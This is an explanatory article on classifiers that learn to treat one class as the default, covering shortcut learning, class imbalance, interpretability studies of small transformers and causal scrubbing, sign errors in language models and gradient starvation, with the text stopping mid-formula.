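# Classifiers that treat one class as the default: how they learn it, why accuracy hides it and how to test for it

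## What does it mean for a classifier to treat one class as the default?

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels to each input, such as spam or not spam, malicious or harmless, fake or real. Usually one label names what the classifier is meant to detect, and that label is called the positive class. The default class is the label the classifier gives when it finds none of the evidence it has learned to use. A classifier has to label unfamiliar inputs too, so some default is hard to avoid. The default does harm when the evidence the classifier has learned differs from the evidence that defines the task, and ordinary tests can miss this problem completely.

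Most classifiers turn the input into features, which are measurable properties such as the words in a document or the texture of an image, and then combine the features into a single number. *Handcrafted Feature Fusion for Reliable Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2026), for example, labels real images 0 and synthetic images 1. Its classifier uses the features to compute a probability p that an image is synthetic, and answers "synthetic" whenever p reaches a threshold.

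Behind the probability stands a raw score, the logit. In the simplest kind of model it is a weighted sum,

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the features, the w's are weights that training sets, and b is the bias term, a constant that the model adds whatever the input is. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the logit into a probability, so that z = 0 corresponds to p = 0.5. If all the features are zero, only b remains. In a model this simple, with the threshold at 0.5, the sign of the bias term therefore fixes the default class. In a deep network the default need not sit in any one constant, but the question of what the model answers when it finds nothing is the same.

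Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its answers fit a set of labelled examples. Developers then measure its accuracy on test data that was not used in training. They usually get both sets by splitting one collection at random, so the test data is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source or combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on in-distribution tests and fails on out-of-distribution ones. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new images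 of the same kind but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Either feature was enough to classify the training images correctly, so the network could not have worked out from them which one its designers meant.

A one-sided rule uses evidence of only one class and assigns the other class when that evidence is missing. For example, some image detectors classify a picture as real unless they find a familiar artefact. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) calls this default a "sink class". A one-sided rule is reversed when the task defines one class by its evidence but the model has learned signs of the opposite class instead. If the task is to detect a property, a model with a reversed rule predicts that the property is present unless the input contains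 a sign of its absence.

### The contract example

Suppose a law firm wants a model to answer the question "does this contract contain a termination clause?" Half of the firm's training contracts contain one. The other half do not, and they all come from one template that includes the word "perpetual", which never appears in the contracts with a termination clause. The intended rule is "yes if there is a termination clause", but the model learns a reversed rule, "yes unless the word 'perpetual' appears".

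| The contract contains | Present in the training data? | Answer under the intended rule | Answer under the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a termination clause only | present | yes | yes |
| "perpetual" only | present | no | no |
| neither | absent | no | yes |
| both | absent | yes | no |

The two rules agree on the top two rows, which are the only cases in the training data. A random test split would contain only those cases too, so the learned rule would score 100%. The learned rule gets both of the bottom rows wrong. It labels a short agreement that never mentions termination "yes" and a perpetual licence with a termination clause "no".

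Let x₁ be 1 if the contract has the clause and x₂ be 1 if it has the word "perpetual". The intended rule could be z = −4 + 8x₁ and the learned rule z = 4 − 8x₂. Both give a logit of +4 to a contract with only the clause and −4 to one with only "perpetual", or probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02. Their training loss, the penalty that training minimises, is therefore identical. For a contract with neither, the first formula gives −4 and the second +4. A third formula, z = 4x₁ − 4x₂, fits the training contracts equally well but doesn't treat either class as the default. It gives a logit of 0 to contracts with both features or neither, the two combinations missing from the training data. So these data do not force the model to learn a one-sided rule, and something other than fit decides which of the three formulas it learns.

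Real networks trained on the same task can learn different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks on strings of brackets for which two different rules give the same labels. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution data. On strings where the rules disagree, some networks followed one rule, some followed the other, and a third group used only the first symbol.

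The closest published match to the contract model is in Raff and Holt's *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023). In multiple instance learning, each input is a bag of items, and the bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive, much as one malignant cell is enough for a diagnosis of cancer. Raff and Holt built artificial data with a conspicuous marker item that does not affect the true label. In training, every negative bag contains the marker, and every positive bag contains a truly positive item and no marker. In testing, negative bags contain neither the marker nor a positive item, and positive bags contain both. The two kinds of training bag match the top two rows of the contract table, and the two kinds of test bag match the bottom two.

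Four of the five widely used deep models in the experiment had an accuracy of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing. The fifth, a Hopfield network, hardly learned the training data. Raff and Holt describe the fault as "defaulting to 'positive' labels until seeing a negative counter-example". They argue that only two logical rules separate the training bags, "a positive item is present" and "the marker is absent". Combinations of the two would also fit, but a model that required both a positive item and no marker would still have labelled the negative test bags correctly, and the models that failed labelled no test bags correctly. An older design, mi-Net, reached 0.993 on the same test. It scores each item separately and uses the highest score as the bag's score, so the absence of an item cannot count in favour of "positive". Raff and Holt deliberately made the marker easy to learn, so the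 experiment shows that popular models can learn a reversed rule, but does not show how often they do so on natural data.

### "Some" and "not every"

A rule of the form "yes unless" is not wrong because of its form. In logic, "some item has P" means the same as "it is not the case that every item lacks P":

∃x P(x) ≡ ¬∀x ¬P(x)

A model that checks whether a contract contains a termination clause could answer "yes" if some sentence is one, or it could answer "yes" by default and "no" only if every sentence is something else. Both rules give the intended answer on every possible contract, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

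The contract model checks whether the word "perpetual" appears instead of whether every sentence lacks the clause. The rule "yes unless N", where N is the learned sign, matches the intended rule only if N is the negation of the property, meaning it is true exactly when the clause is missing. The rule fails when N and the clause are both absent (the third row of the table) or both present (the fourth).

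Such substitutes are to be expected, because a model can confirm from one sentence that a termination clause is present but has to go through the whole document to confirm that there is none. A short, local sign of absence is usually something that happened to accompany absence in the training data, such as the features of a particular template.

In some tasks, treating one class as the default is correct by definition. A string of brackets, for example, is balanced unless something in it violates the nesting rules. Raff and Holt's bags are negative by default for a similar reason. A bag is negative only if all its items are negative, but it is positive if at least one item is positive. Swapping the two labels would therefore change the task, unlike swapping the labels for cats and dogs.

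A classifier can also have the right default and still make errors. The rule "yes if the heading 'Termination' appears" defaults to "no", as the task intends, but it misses a termination clause that the drafter has put under "Duration". It checks only for the one heading and answers "no" whenever that heading is absent.

### Shortcuts, formally

The contract model has plainly taken a shortcut, but the word has had several meanings. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three: a feature that works in-distribution and fails elsewhere, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that is brittle under adversarial changes to the input. Their own definition is about behaviour. It compares two features, α and β, by what a model f does with pairs of inputs on which the features conflict. Let Ω_α be the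 set of pairs that differ in α and agree in β, and Ω_β the set of pairs that differ in β and agree in α. For each set (k stands for α or β) one computes the average

S_k(f) = E[ same_f − same_Y ] over the pairs in Ω_k

where same_f is 1 if the model gives both inputs the same label and 0 if it does not, and same_Y is the equivalent for the correct labels. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if S_α is smaller than S_β. The size of the shortcut bias is (S_β − S_α)/2, which runs up to 1.

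Here α is the word "perpetual" and β is the termination clause. Two contracts that differ only in the word have the same correct answer, but the learned rule gives them different answers, so S_α = 0 − 1 = −1. Two contracts that differ only in the clause have different correct answers, but the learned rule gives them the same answer, so S_β = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the maximum. Under the intended rule, both averages are 0, and so is the bias. Every conflicting pair consists of one contract from the top half of the table and one from the bottom half. The training data therefore contains no such pairs, and the firm could not calculate the bias from it, however many contracts it collected from the same sources.

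Testers have to create the missing combinations deliberately. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes how to do this for policies that follow language instructions. Training pairs task A with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B, and the test swaps the cues. The shortcut rate is the share of these out-of-distribution runs in which the policy attempts the task paired with the cue in training.

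*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives another definition, which fits the contract case less well. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must carry information about the target that the core part lacks, during training but not in deployment. In the firm's training data, the clause alone determines the label, so the word "perpetual" adds no information once we know whether the clause is present. Strictly, then, the word is not spurious, although the model depends on it alone. The definition would apply if the core part were only an imperfect reading of the clause, which is perhaps the realistic case given how legal prose is written. The definition by conflicting pairs is more convenient for studying defaults because it depends on what the model does.

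### Class sizes and swapped labels

A model may also answer "no" too often simply because most of its training examples were negative. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, start from the best possible classifier, which answers "positive" when

π₁f₁(x) ≥ π₀f₀(x)

Here π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the positive and the negative class, and f₁(x) and f₀(x) measure how typical the input x is of each. The evidence for "positive", f₁/f₀, has to reach π₀/π₁. If there are ten contracts without a termination clause for every one that has it, the evidence must favour the clause by ten to one before "yes" is the better answer. Compared with equal class sizes, the bias term drops by ln 10, or about 2.3. This is sound as long as the model is later used on contracts in the same proportions. However, the imbalance also gives a model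 that has learned nothing a high accuracy. In the data of *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), 9% of the images are synthetic, so answering "real" every time is 91% accurate.

This kind of leaning changes only the cut-off, not the model's evidence, so moving the cut-off back can correct it. *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 examples per data set, 30 to 170 of them positive, in which the feature weights stayed fixed and only the bias term changed. Without a correction, the error rose clearly when the classes were very unequal. A correction derived from theory removed much of the increase and came close to the best bias term that could be chosen using the test data. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports something similar for TabPFN, a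 network for tabular data. Its probabilities are reliable when the classes are balanced but drift towards the larger class when they are not, and changing the threshold can be enough to correct this.

Changing the threshold cannot fix the contract model. Its two classes were already the same size, and it gives a logit of +4 both to a contract with only the clause and to a contract with neither, so any threshold treats the two alike. A model that leans toward the larger class looks the same on a blank input, because it also predicts its default class when it has no evidence. Strong evidence for the other class distinguishes the two kinds of model. The prediction changes if the model only leans toward the larger class, but not if it follows a one-sided rule that ignores that evidence.

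Systematically swapped labels are a different fault. If someone at the firm codes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1 by mistake, the model may learn the intended distinction perfectly and still get all four rows of the table wrong. Swapping its two outputs would correct every row, whereas swapping the contract model's outputs would correct the bottom two rows but make the top two wrong.

Attackers can deliberately swap labels, usually only some of them. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), the accuracy of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels were wrong. A model can learn a reversed rule even when every label is correct, but anyone who sees only the inputs where it fails can easily mistake the reversed rule for a label swap. For example, the four failing models of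 Raff and Holt mislabelled every test bag, as a model with swapped labels would, and only their perfect training scores rule out that explanation.

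## What do small, fully inspected networks show?

Testing a classifier on new inputs can show which label it assigns by default, but not how it computes that label. In a very small network, researchers can follow the calculation from input to output and see which class the network computes evidence for. The networks in this section are all transformers, the type used in current language models. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which here are numbers, signs or brackets. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and layers of simple units called neurons transform the information at each position.

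### A subtraction network that assumes "plus"

One developer trained a one-layer transformer to subtract two-digit numbers. Given "46 − 16 =", the network must first output the sign of the result, "+", and then the number, 30. Choosing the sign is a binary classification. The developer counted zero as positive, so the correct sign for a − b is "−" if b is larger than a and "+" otherwise.

When a is larger, the logit for "+" is about 20 and the logit for "−" is about 0, and neither changes much with the size of the difference. When b is larger, the "+" logit falls in a straight line as the difference grows, and the "−" logit rises at the same rate. With constants k₊ and k₋ and a slope m greater than 0, this gives

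ℓ₊ ≈ k₊ if a ≥ b, and k₊ − m(b − a) if a < b

ℓ₋ ≈ k₋ if a ≥ b, and k₋ + m(b − a) if a < b

The network chooses "+" as long as ℓ₊ is the higher of the two, and the gap between them is

ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ ≈ (k₊ − k₋) − 2m · max(0, b − a)

The last term is zero for every problem with a ≥ b. The network measures how far b exceeds a but not how far a exceeds b, and it outputs "+" when the term is zero. This is a one-sided rule with "+" as the default class. The default causes no errors here, because "+" is the correct answer exactly when b is not larger than a.

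The "max" in the formula comes from the ReLU, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. It turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Attention heads bring both numbers to the position of the equals sign, and the neurons there combine them. In neuron 17, for example, the sum is about 0.126 − 0.024(a − b), so the neuron outputs 0 whenever a exceeds b by six or more. For 90 − 20 the sum is −1.55 and the output is 0, while for 20 − 90 the sum and the output are both 1.81. Most neurons of this kind raise the "−" logit and lower the "+" logit.

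Of the network's 512 neurons, 270 responded noticeably to a − b. The developer tested their role by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what depends on it. Setting the outputs of the 270 neurons to zero cut the accuracy of the sign from 98.5% to 12.7%, while zeroing the other 242 left it at 98.5%. In another test, the developer replaced every neuron's input sum with a straight-line function of a − b, and accuracy was still 97.9%. The sign therefore depends almost entirely on a − b.

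If the 270 neurons supplied only the evidence for "−", the network without them should have answered "+" every time and been right on about half of the problems. Its accuracy was only 12.7%, so the ablation must have damaged the default as well. The network can output any token at this position, so it may often have produced a number instead of a sign, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

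The default is clearer when the two numbers are blanked out. The developer did this by setting their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the network, to zero. The logits were then 18.6 for "+" and 6.21 for "−", and accuracy was 50.5%, the same as for a network that always answers "+". According to the developer, the network "hedges". The answer is "+" in 5,050 of the 10,000 possible problems, so "+" is the slightly better guess without any other information.

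The logits do not fit this explanation. The odds of "+" against "−" are e raised to the gap between the two logits, so a gap of 12.4 means odds of about 240,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9996%. A network that hedged would give "+" a probability of 50.5%, a gap of only 0.02. The loss does not fit either. Blanking out the numbers multiplied it by about 100, from 0.068 to roughly 7. Near-certainty in "+" gives a loss of about 12.4 on each problem with a negative result. Those are 49.5% of the problems, so the average loss is about 6.1, whereas hedging would give an average of only 0.69.

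Training never included a problem without numbers, so it did not push the network's answer to a blank problem towards the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises training loss if the input is ignored. The class shares could still explain why the default is "+" rather than "−". It would take many training runs to find out, because the shares are so close (50.5% and 49.5%) that the random starting weights may have determined the default instead.

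The size of the gap also suggests that the formulas oversimplify. There are 99 problems in which b is larger by one and 98 in which it is larger by two. If the accuracy of 98.5% covers all 10,000 problems, the network gets only about 150 wrong, so it has to switch to "−" almost as soon as b exceeds a. To close a gap of 12.4 that quickly, m would have to be above 3, and the "+" logit would drop to nearly −300 for the most negative results. The "+" logit has probably lost some of its lead by the time the two numbers are equal. Neuron 17, for example, becomes active while a is still larger than b by five.

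*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a proposal by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for testing explanations of networks, argues more generally that zeroing can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal operation. This objection applies to both the blank problem and the 270 neurons. The flat logits for a > b are better evidence of the default because they come from ordinary problems. A follow-up by the same developer, *2 digit subtraction*, reports a bug in the first calculation of how the attention heads feed the neurons, so that part of the original account is unreliable. The logits and ablation results don't depend on that calculation because they come from running the network.

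### A bracket checker that looks for faults

Redwood Research examined a network that labels strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it labels 99.99% of random strings correctly. According to the team, it reads each string from the right and calculates the share of opening brackets in every ending of the string, meaning the last bracket, the last two, and so on up to the whole string. It then applies two tests. The count test requires the share for the whole string to be exactly one half. The horizon test requires that no ending has a share above one half, since otherwise some bracket opens and never closes.

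| String | Share of "(" in the whole string | Highest share in any ending | Count test | Horizon test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1/2 | 1/2 | pass | pass | balanced |
| `())` | 1/3 | 1/3 | fail | pass | unbalanced |
| `())(` | 1/2 | 1 | pass | fail | unbalanced |
| `(()(` | 3/4 | 1 | fail | fail | unbalanced |

The network labels a string "unbalanced" if it fails either test, so "balanced" is logically the default, as the task requires. The mechanism is less one-sided than that of the subtraction network, which outputs "+" when its heads give no signal. Here, two heads carry the result of the count test to the output, and a third carries the result of the horizon test. These heads push towards "balanced" when a string passes and towards "unbalanced" when it fails.

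### Testing the explanation by causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing checks an account like this by swapping parts of the calculation between inputs. If the account is right about what each part does, swaps that preserve the relevant information should not change the answer. The method works as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of steps, and state which part of the network carries out each step.
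2. Pick a reference string at random. Its correct label will be used to score the result.
3. For each part that the hypothesis includes, pick another string that agrees with the reference on the feature this part is supposed to compute. Replace the part's activations (its internal values) with those from the other string.
4. If the hypothesis also covers how that part gets its own input, repeat the third step further back in the network.
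5. Give every part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant the activations from a random string.
6. Calculate the output and its loss, and average over many reference strings.

Suppose the reference is `(())`, which passes both tests. The count heads could receive their activations from `())(`, which passes the count test, and the horizon head from `())`, which passes the horizon test. Neither string is balanced, but the network should still output "balanced" if the hypothesis is correct.

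The team scored each hypothesis by the share of the loss that it "recovers", where 100% is the loss of the untouched network and 0% is the loss of a network whose outputs have been shuffled among the strings. The last row of the table is derived from the class shares and is not among the original results.

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing changed (untouched network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
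| two heads for the count test, one for the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| the same, but the count heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| also where the count heads get their input | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| instead, what the horizon head receives from each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| the same, with a more exact measure of the shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| the detailed accounts of both tests together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
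| outputs shuffled at random | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| constant prediction: 26% "balanced" for every string | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

Only 26% of the test strings are balanced. A model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57

On the team's scale, where shuffled outputs mark 0%, the constant prediction recovers 87% of the loss. It scores well above the combined hypothesis and about the same as several of the others. The team later acknowledged in a comment that the results should have included this comparison. If the constant prediction marks 0% instead, the best hypothesis recovers 48%, the simplest one 9%, and the combined one a negative percentage.

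The comment also defends the explanation on the grounds that the network is extremely confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. The figures support this. Shuffling makes about 39% of the answers wrong and raises the loss to 4.30, so the loss averages about 11 per wrong answer. A scrubbed network with a few confident mistakes can have a higher loss than the constant prediction and still classify more strings correctly, as the combined hypothesis does (82% against 74%). The hypotheses clearly capture something about the network, but a figure such as "88% recovered" makes them sound far more complete than they are.

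The loss was also much higher on balanced strings. Under the simplest hypothesis, it averaged 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones, close to the 1.35 and 0.30 that the constant prediction would have scored. Much of the loss came from strings such as `)()(`, which have equal numbers of both brackets but start with a closing one. That hypothesis allowed the swap to use them as examples of passing the count test, although the count heads treat them as failing it. When the hypothesis included the check on the first bracket, the loss fell to 0.65 on balanced strings and 0.18 on unbalanced ones.

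This lean towards "unbalanced" arises because a single sign of failure outweighs any number of passes. It doesn't mean that the original network defaults to "unbalanced". When the team drew the horizon head's input separately for each position, the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. A small error rate is enough to cause this. If each of 40 positions has a 2% chance of carrying a stray sign of failure, more than half of all balanced strings will contain at least one. Any rule of the form "yes unless something is wrong" is fragile in the same way when its fault detector is noisy.

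Redwood Research points out that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data, which limits its use for identifying shortcuts. In the law firm's training contracts, the termination clause and the word "perpetual" each determine the other, so causal scrubbing would accept "the network detects a termination clause" and "the network detects the word 'perpetual'" equally readily. Even when we can inspect the inside of a network, we still need inputs on which the two rules give different answers.

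### 270 networks and three fallback rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 classifiers on bracket strings. Half of the training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while the other half had neither property. They then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. On these, the networks tended towards one of three rules, which the study calls EQUAL-COUNT, NESTED and FIRST-SYMBOL.

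| String | In the training data? | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | FIRST-SYMBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()(())` | present | true | true | true |
| `(()()` | present | false | false | true |
| `)((()` | present | false | false | false |
| `())(` | absent | true | false | true |
| `)()(` | absent | true | false | false |

An EQUAL-COUNT network labels all the new strings "true". It has learned to detect unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and it treats every other string as correct. It did not learn to detect a bracket that closes before it opens, because every false string in the training data had unequal numbers and counting was enough to give the right answer. Checking the order alone would not have been enough, since a string such as `(()` is unbalanced although no bracket closes too early. "True" is the intended default for this task, and the errors occur because the network checks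 for only one of the two faults.

Sixty-six of the 270 networks followed EQUAL-COUNT on every new string. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of these strings "false", as NESTED requires, but only three of those 28 labelled them all "false". Many networks fell in between, so the three rules describe clusters of networks and not every individual network.

The 12 FIRST-SYMBOL networks (a percentage elsewhere in the paper implies 14) output "true" if the first bracket is open and "false" if it is closed, but only on the new strings. On familiar data this rule would be right only 75% of the time, and these networks were right at least 99% of the time, so they must have been using something else there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, when a classifier's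 usual evidence is missing, a weak leftover feature can decide the answer, and the label then varies between inputs for reasons unrelated to the task instead of defaulting to one fixed class.

Depth strongly influenced which rule a network learned. Of the 66 perfect EQUAL-COUNT networks, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. One-layer networks never learned NESTED, two-layer networks mostly came close to it, and three-layer networks varied widely. The effect of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, also depended on depth. It favoured EQUAL-COUNT in networks with one or three layers and NESTED in those with two. All the FIRST-SYMBOL networks had one layer and no weight decay. Weight decay makes networks more consistent, but it does not always prevent them from learning an incomplete rule.

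Networks with the same design and the same data sometimes differed by more than 90 percentage points on the new strings, solely because they started from different random weights or saw the examples in a different order. Early in training, networks tended to fall back on "false" for the new strings, but many later switched to "true". The study also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time, for comparison. Each LSTM labelled more than 60% of the new strings "false", and none learned EQUAL-COUNT.

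### Heads that predict a rule without causing it

Li and colleagues then searched the networks for parts that might detect the neglected kind of counter-example. A string's depth at a given position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. It becomes negative as soon as a bracket closes that was never opened, which happens in every new string. Some attention heads, which Li and colleagues call negative-depth detectors, attend most to the positions where depth is negative. Others, the sign-matching heads, attend to those positions if the string ends at a negative depth and to the remaining positions otherwise.

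Networks with either type of head were more likely to follow NESTED. This held even when the researchers identified the heads using only familiar strings, so the heads helped to predict how a network would treat strings of a kind it had never seen. However, a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings acted as negative-depth detectors on the new ones.

To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the new strings fell in networks with negative-depth detectors, as expected if these heads find the counter-examples, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads had therefore counteracted NESTED, although their presence predicted just as well that a network followed it. This ablation changed all the heads at once, so it cannot show which ones caused the effect, but ablating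 single heads gave weaker results in the same direction.

On familiar strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average, so anyone testing the heads on ordinary validation data would have concluded that they hardly mattered. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation, like an accuracy score, can therefore miss the part of a network that detects a counter-example when the data contains no case that requires that part.

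### From toy networks to large models

One small network is enough to prove that ordinary training can produce a one-sided rule. But it provides little evidence about whether a large model will have a default class, or which class that will be. Language models that have to choose a sign illustrate how hard this is to predict.

Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, gave subtraction problems to eight pretrained models, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Nearly all did well when the result was positive and badly when it was negative, often because they gave the right digits but left out the minus sign. OLMo-2-32B, for instance, answered 14% of the problems with a negative result correctly, or 97% when the sign was ignored.

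This looks like the subtraction network's default, but the cause seems to be different. In three of the models, a simple classifier trained on the final layer's activations could tell positive from negative results with over 99% accuracy, so the activations contained the sign even when the model left it out of its answer. The choice also differs slightly, because people rarely write a plus sign before a positive number, and a model that leaves out the minus sign goes straight to the digits. Versions of the same eight models trained to follow instructions got 88% to 100% of the negative results right, so the error is not hard to remove.

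In longer calculations, models can default to minus instead of plus. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied sign errors made by five open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, while solving determinants and integrals. The models wrote a wrong minus about twice as often as a wrong plus. The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign in question and measured how much each layer contributed to the choice. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two late layers pushed towards "−" on the determinants whatever the right answer was, and a layer between them pushed back when the model wrote "+". Minus was therefore a default that other evidence had to overcome, much as plus was in the toy network. In Llama-3.3-70B, one of the last layers instead strengthened whichever sign was already ahead, so there was no fixed preference to overcome.

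Sign prediction can also be much harder to disable in a large model. Zeroing about half of the toy network's neurons destroyed its ability to predict the sign. In Phi-4, overwriting the 15 layers that contributed most reduced the chosen sign's lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a typical lead of 17.8. Agarwal and colleagues also tried subtracting the internal signal for "minus" from each model. In Llama this corrected many wrong minus signs, but in the determinants it also overturned 131 of 138 correct ones. In Phi-4 it changed almost nothing. Finding a default inside a large model therefore does not guarantee that it can be removed, or that removing it would make the model more accurate.

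Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, is even more pessimistic. In a later review of the work, Shlegeris doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and wrote that the results had helped convince the team to stop this kind of research. Shlegeris recommends judging work on the inside of models by whether it helps with a practical task. One such task would be predicting a classifier's answers on inputs that its training data didn't cover. The attention heads in the small bracket networks helped somewhat with this, even where they did not cause the behaviour.

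## Why does training make one class the default, and which one?

Three formulas fit the law firm's training contracts equally well, but only two treat one class as the default. Training determines which formula the model learns, and we can work through that process by hand for a model with a single feature.

### A model with one feature

Suppose that every example of class A has a feature h and no example of class B has it, so h is 1 for A and 0 for B. The two classes are the same size. The model computes the logit

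z = wh + b

and converts it into a probability p that the input belongs to A. An example of A gets the logit w + b, while an example of B gets b alone. The model can therefore label B correctly only if the bias term b is negative, and w then has to be large enough to outweigh it for A.

The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Under the standard loss for classification, each example pushes its own logit by y − p, where y is 1 for A and 0 for B. This difference is the example's error signal. Examples of B cannot push w, because their h is zero. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of A that the model currently gives to examples of A and of B, the average pushes are

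on w: ½(1 − p_A)

on b: ½(1 − p_A) − ½p_B

Both weights start at zero, so both probabilities start at 0.5. The push on w is then 0.25, and the two pushes on b cancel out. Once w has raised p_A above 0.5, the examples of A push b up less than the examples of B push it down, so b begins to fall.

By the time b reaches −3, w is about 6. The model then gives A a probability of 0.95 when h is present and 0.05 when it is absent, so it classifies its training data correctly. But a new example of A that lacks h also gets 0.05. The model classifies it as B with 95% confidence, although it has learned no features of B and so cannot have detected any in the example.

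B may well have a feature of its own, g, that takes the network longer to compute. The gradient on g's weight is proportional to p_B, the error signal of B's examples, which has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.047. By the time the network can compute g, using it would hardly lower the loss, so the network barely learns to use it. The signal never quite reaches zero, so very long training might still teach the network to use g.

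Training also gives little weight to rarer features of A. If a tenth of A's examples also have a second feature, only those examples change its weight, and their errors are smaller because both features count toward A. The second feature's weight therefore stays below a tenth of w, or 0.6. With b at −3, a new example that has only the rare feature gets a logit of at most −2.4, which gives A a probability of at most about 8%, even though the feature never occurs in B.

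### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a network with one hidden layer in which every example of a class has one feature and a share λ of them also has a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class. If training stops once every example of the class has a probability of at least 1 − δ, an input with only the second feature gets at most

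1/(1 + e^(−λL)), where L = ln((1 − δ)/δ)

If training continues until the network reaches 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72% for a feature in a tenth of the examples and 52% for a feature in one out of a hundred. The network in this proof has no bias terms, so its confidence on an input with only a starved feature ends up near 50%. A negative bias term would make the network confidently wrong on that input, as in the one-feature model.

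The same researchers brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained an ordinary deep network on the altered images. The network correctly classified 100% of the altered test images but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The training images still showed the animals' shapes, but brightness alone was enough to remove the error.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can trigger the effect. It trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift in the points, a straight line could separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies against overfitting did not make it use both.

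Researchers also describe a simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest feature that lowers the training error. According to later work summarised by Chou and Hoang (2026) in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, the feature a network relies on depends on both how reliably that feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input.

In their own experiments, Chou and Hoang found that starvation can also help a network get rid of a shortcut. They trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number, which gave the right answer in a fraction r of the training examples. They counted a run as successful if the network at some point correctly classified every example in a test set where the shortcut always fails.

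| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer, one head | 10 of 30 runs | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement in the larger network to "shortcut saturation". Once the shortcut fits 90% of the examples, those examples produce almost no error signal. The remaining 10%, which contradict the shortcut, produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the majority at the end of training. The two-layer networks could apparently use this signal to learn a better rule, while the one-layer networks kept using the shortcut. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 larger networks succeeded at r = 0.9, but 15 of those 21 later fell back.

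This escape requires training examples on which the shortcut fails. In the one-feature model, an example of B that had h would produce an error signal of 0.95, twenty times that of an ordinary example of B. Neither the firm's contracts nor Raff and Holt's training data includes such an example, so nothing in them would make a model change its first rule.

Error signals can also disappear for only part of a task. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks to read two handwritten digits when the only label was their product. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and the second digit are zero, then

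P(product = 0) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

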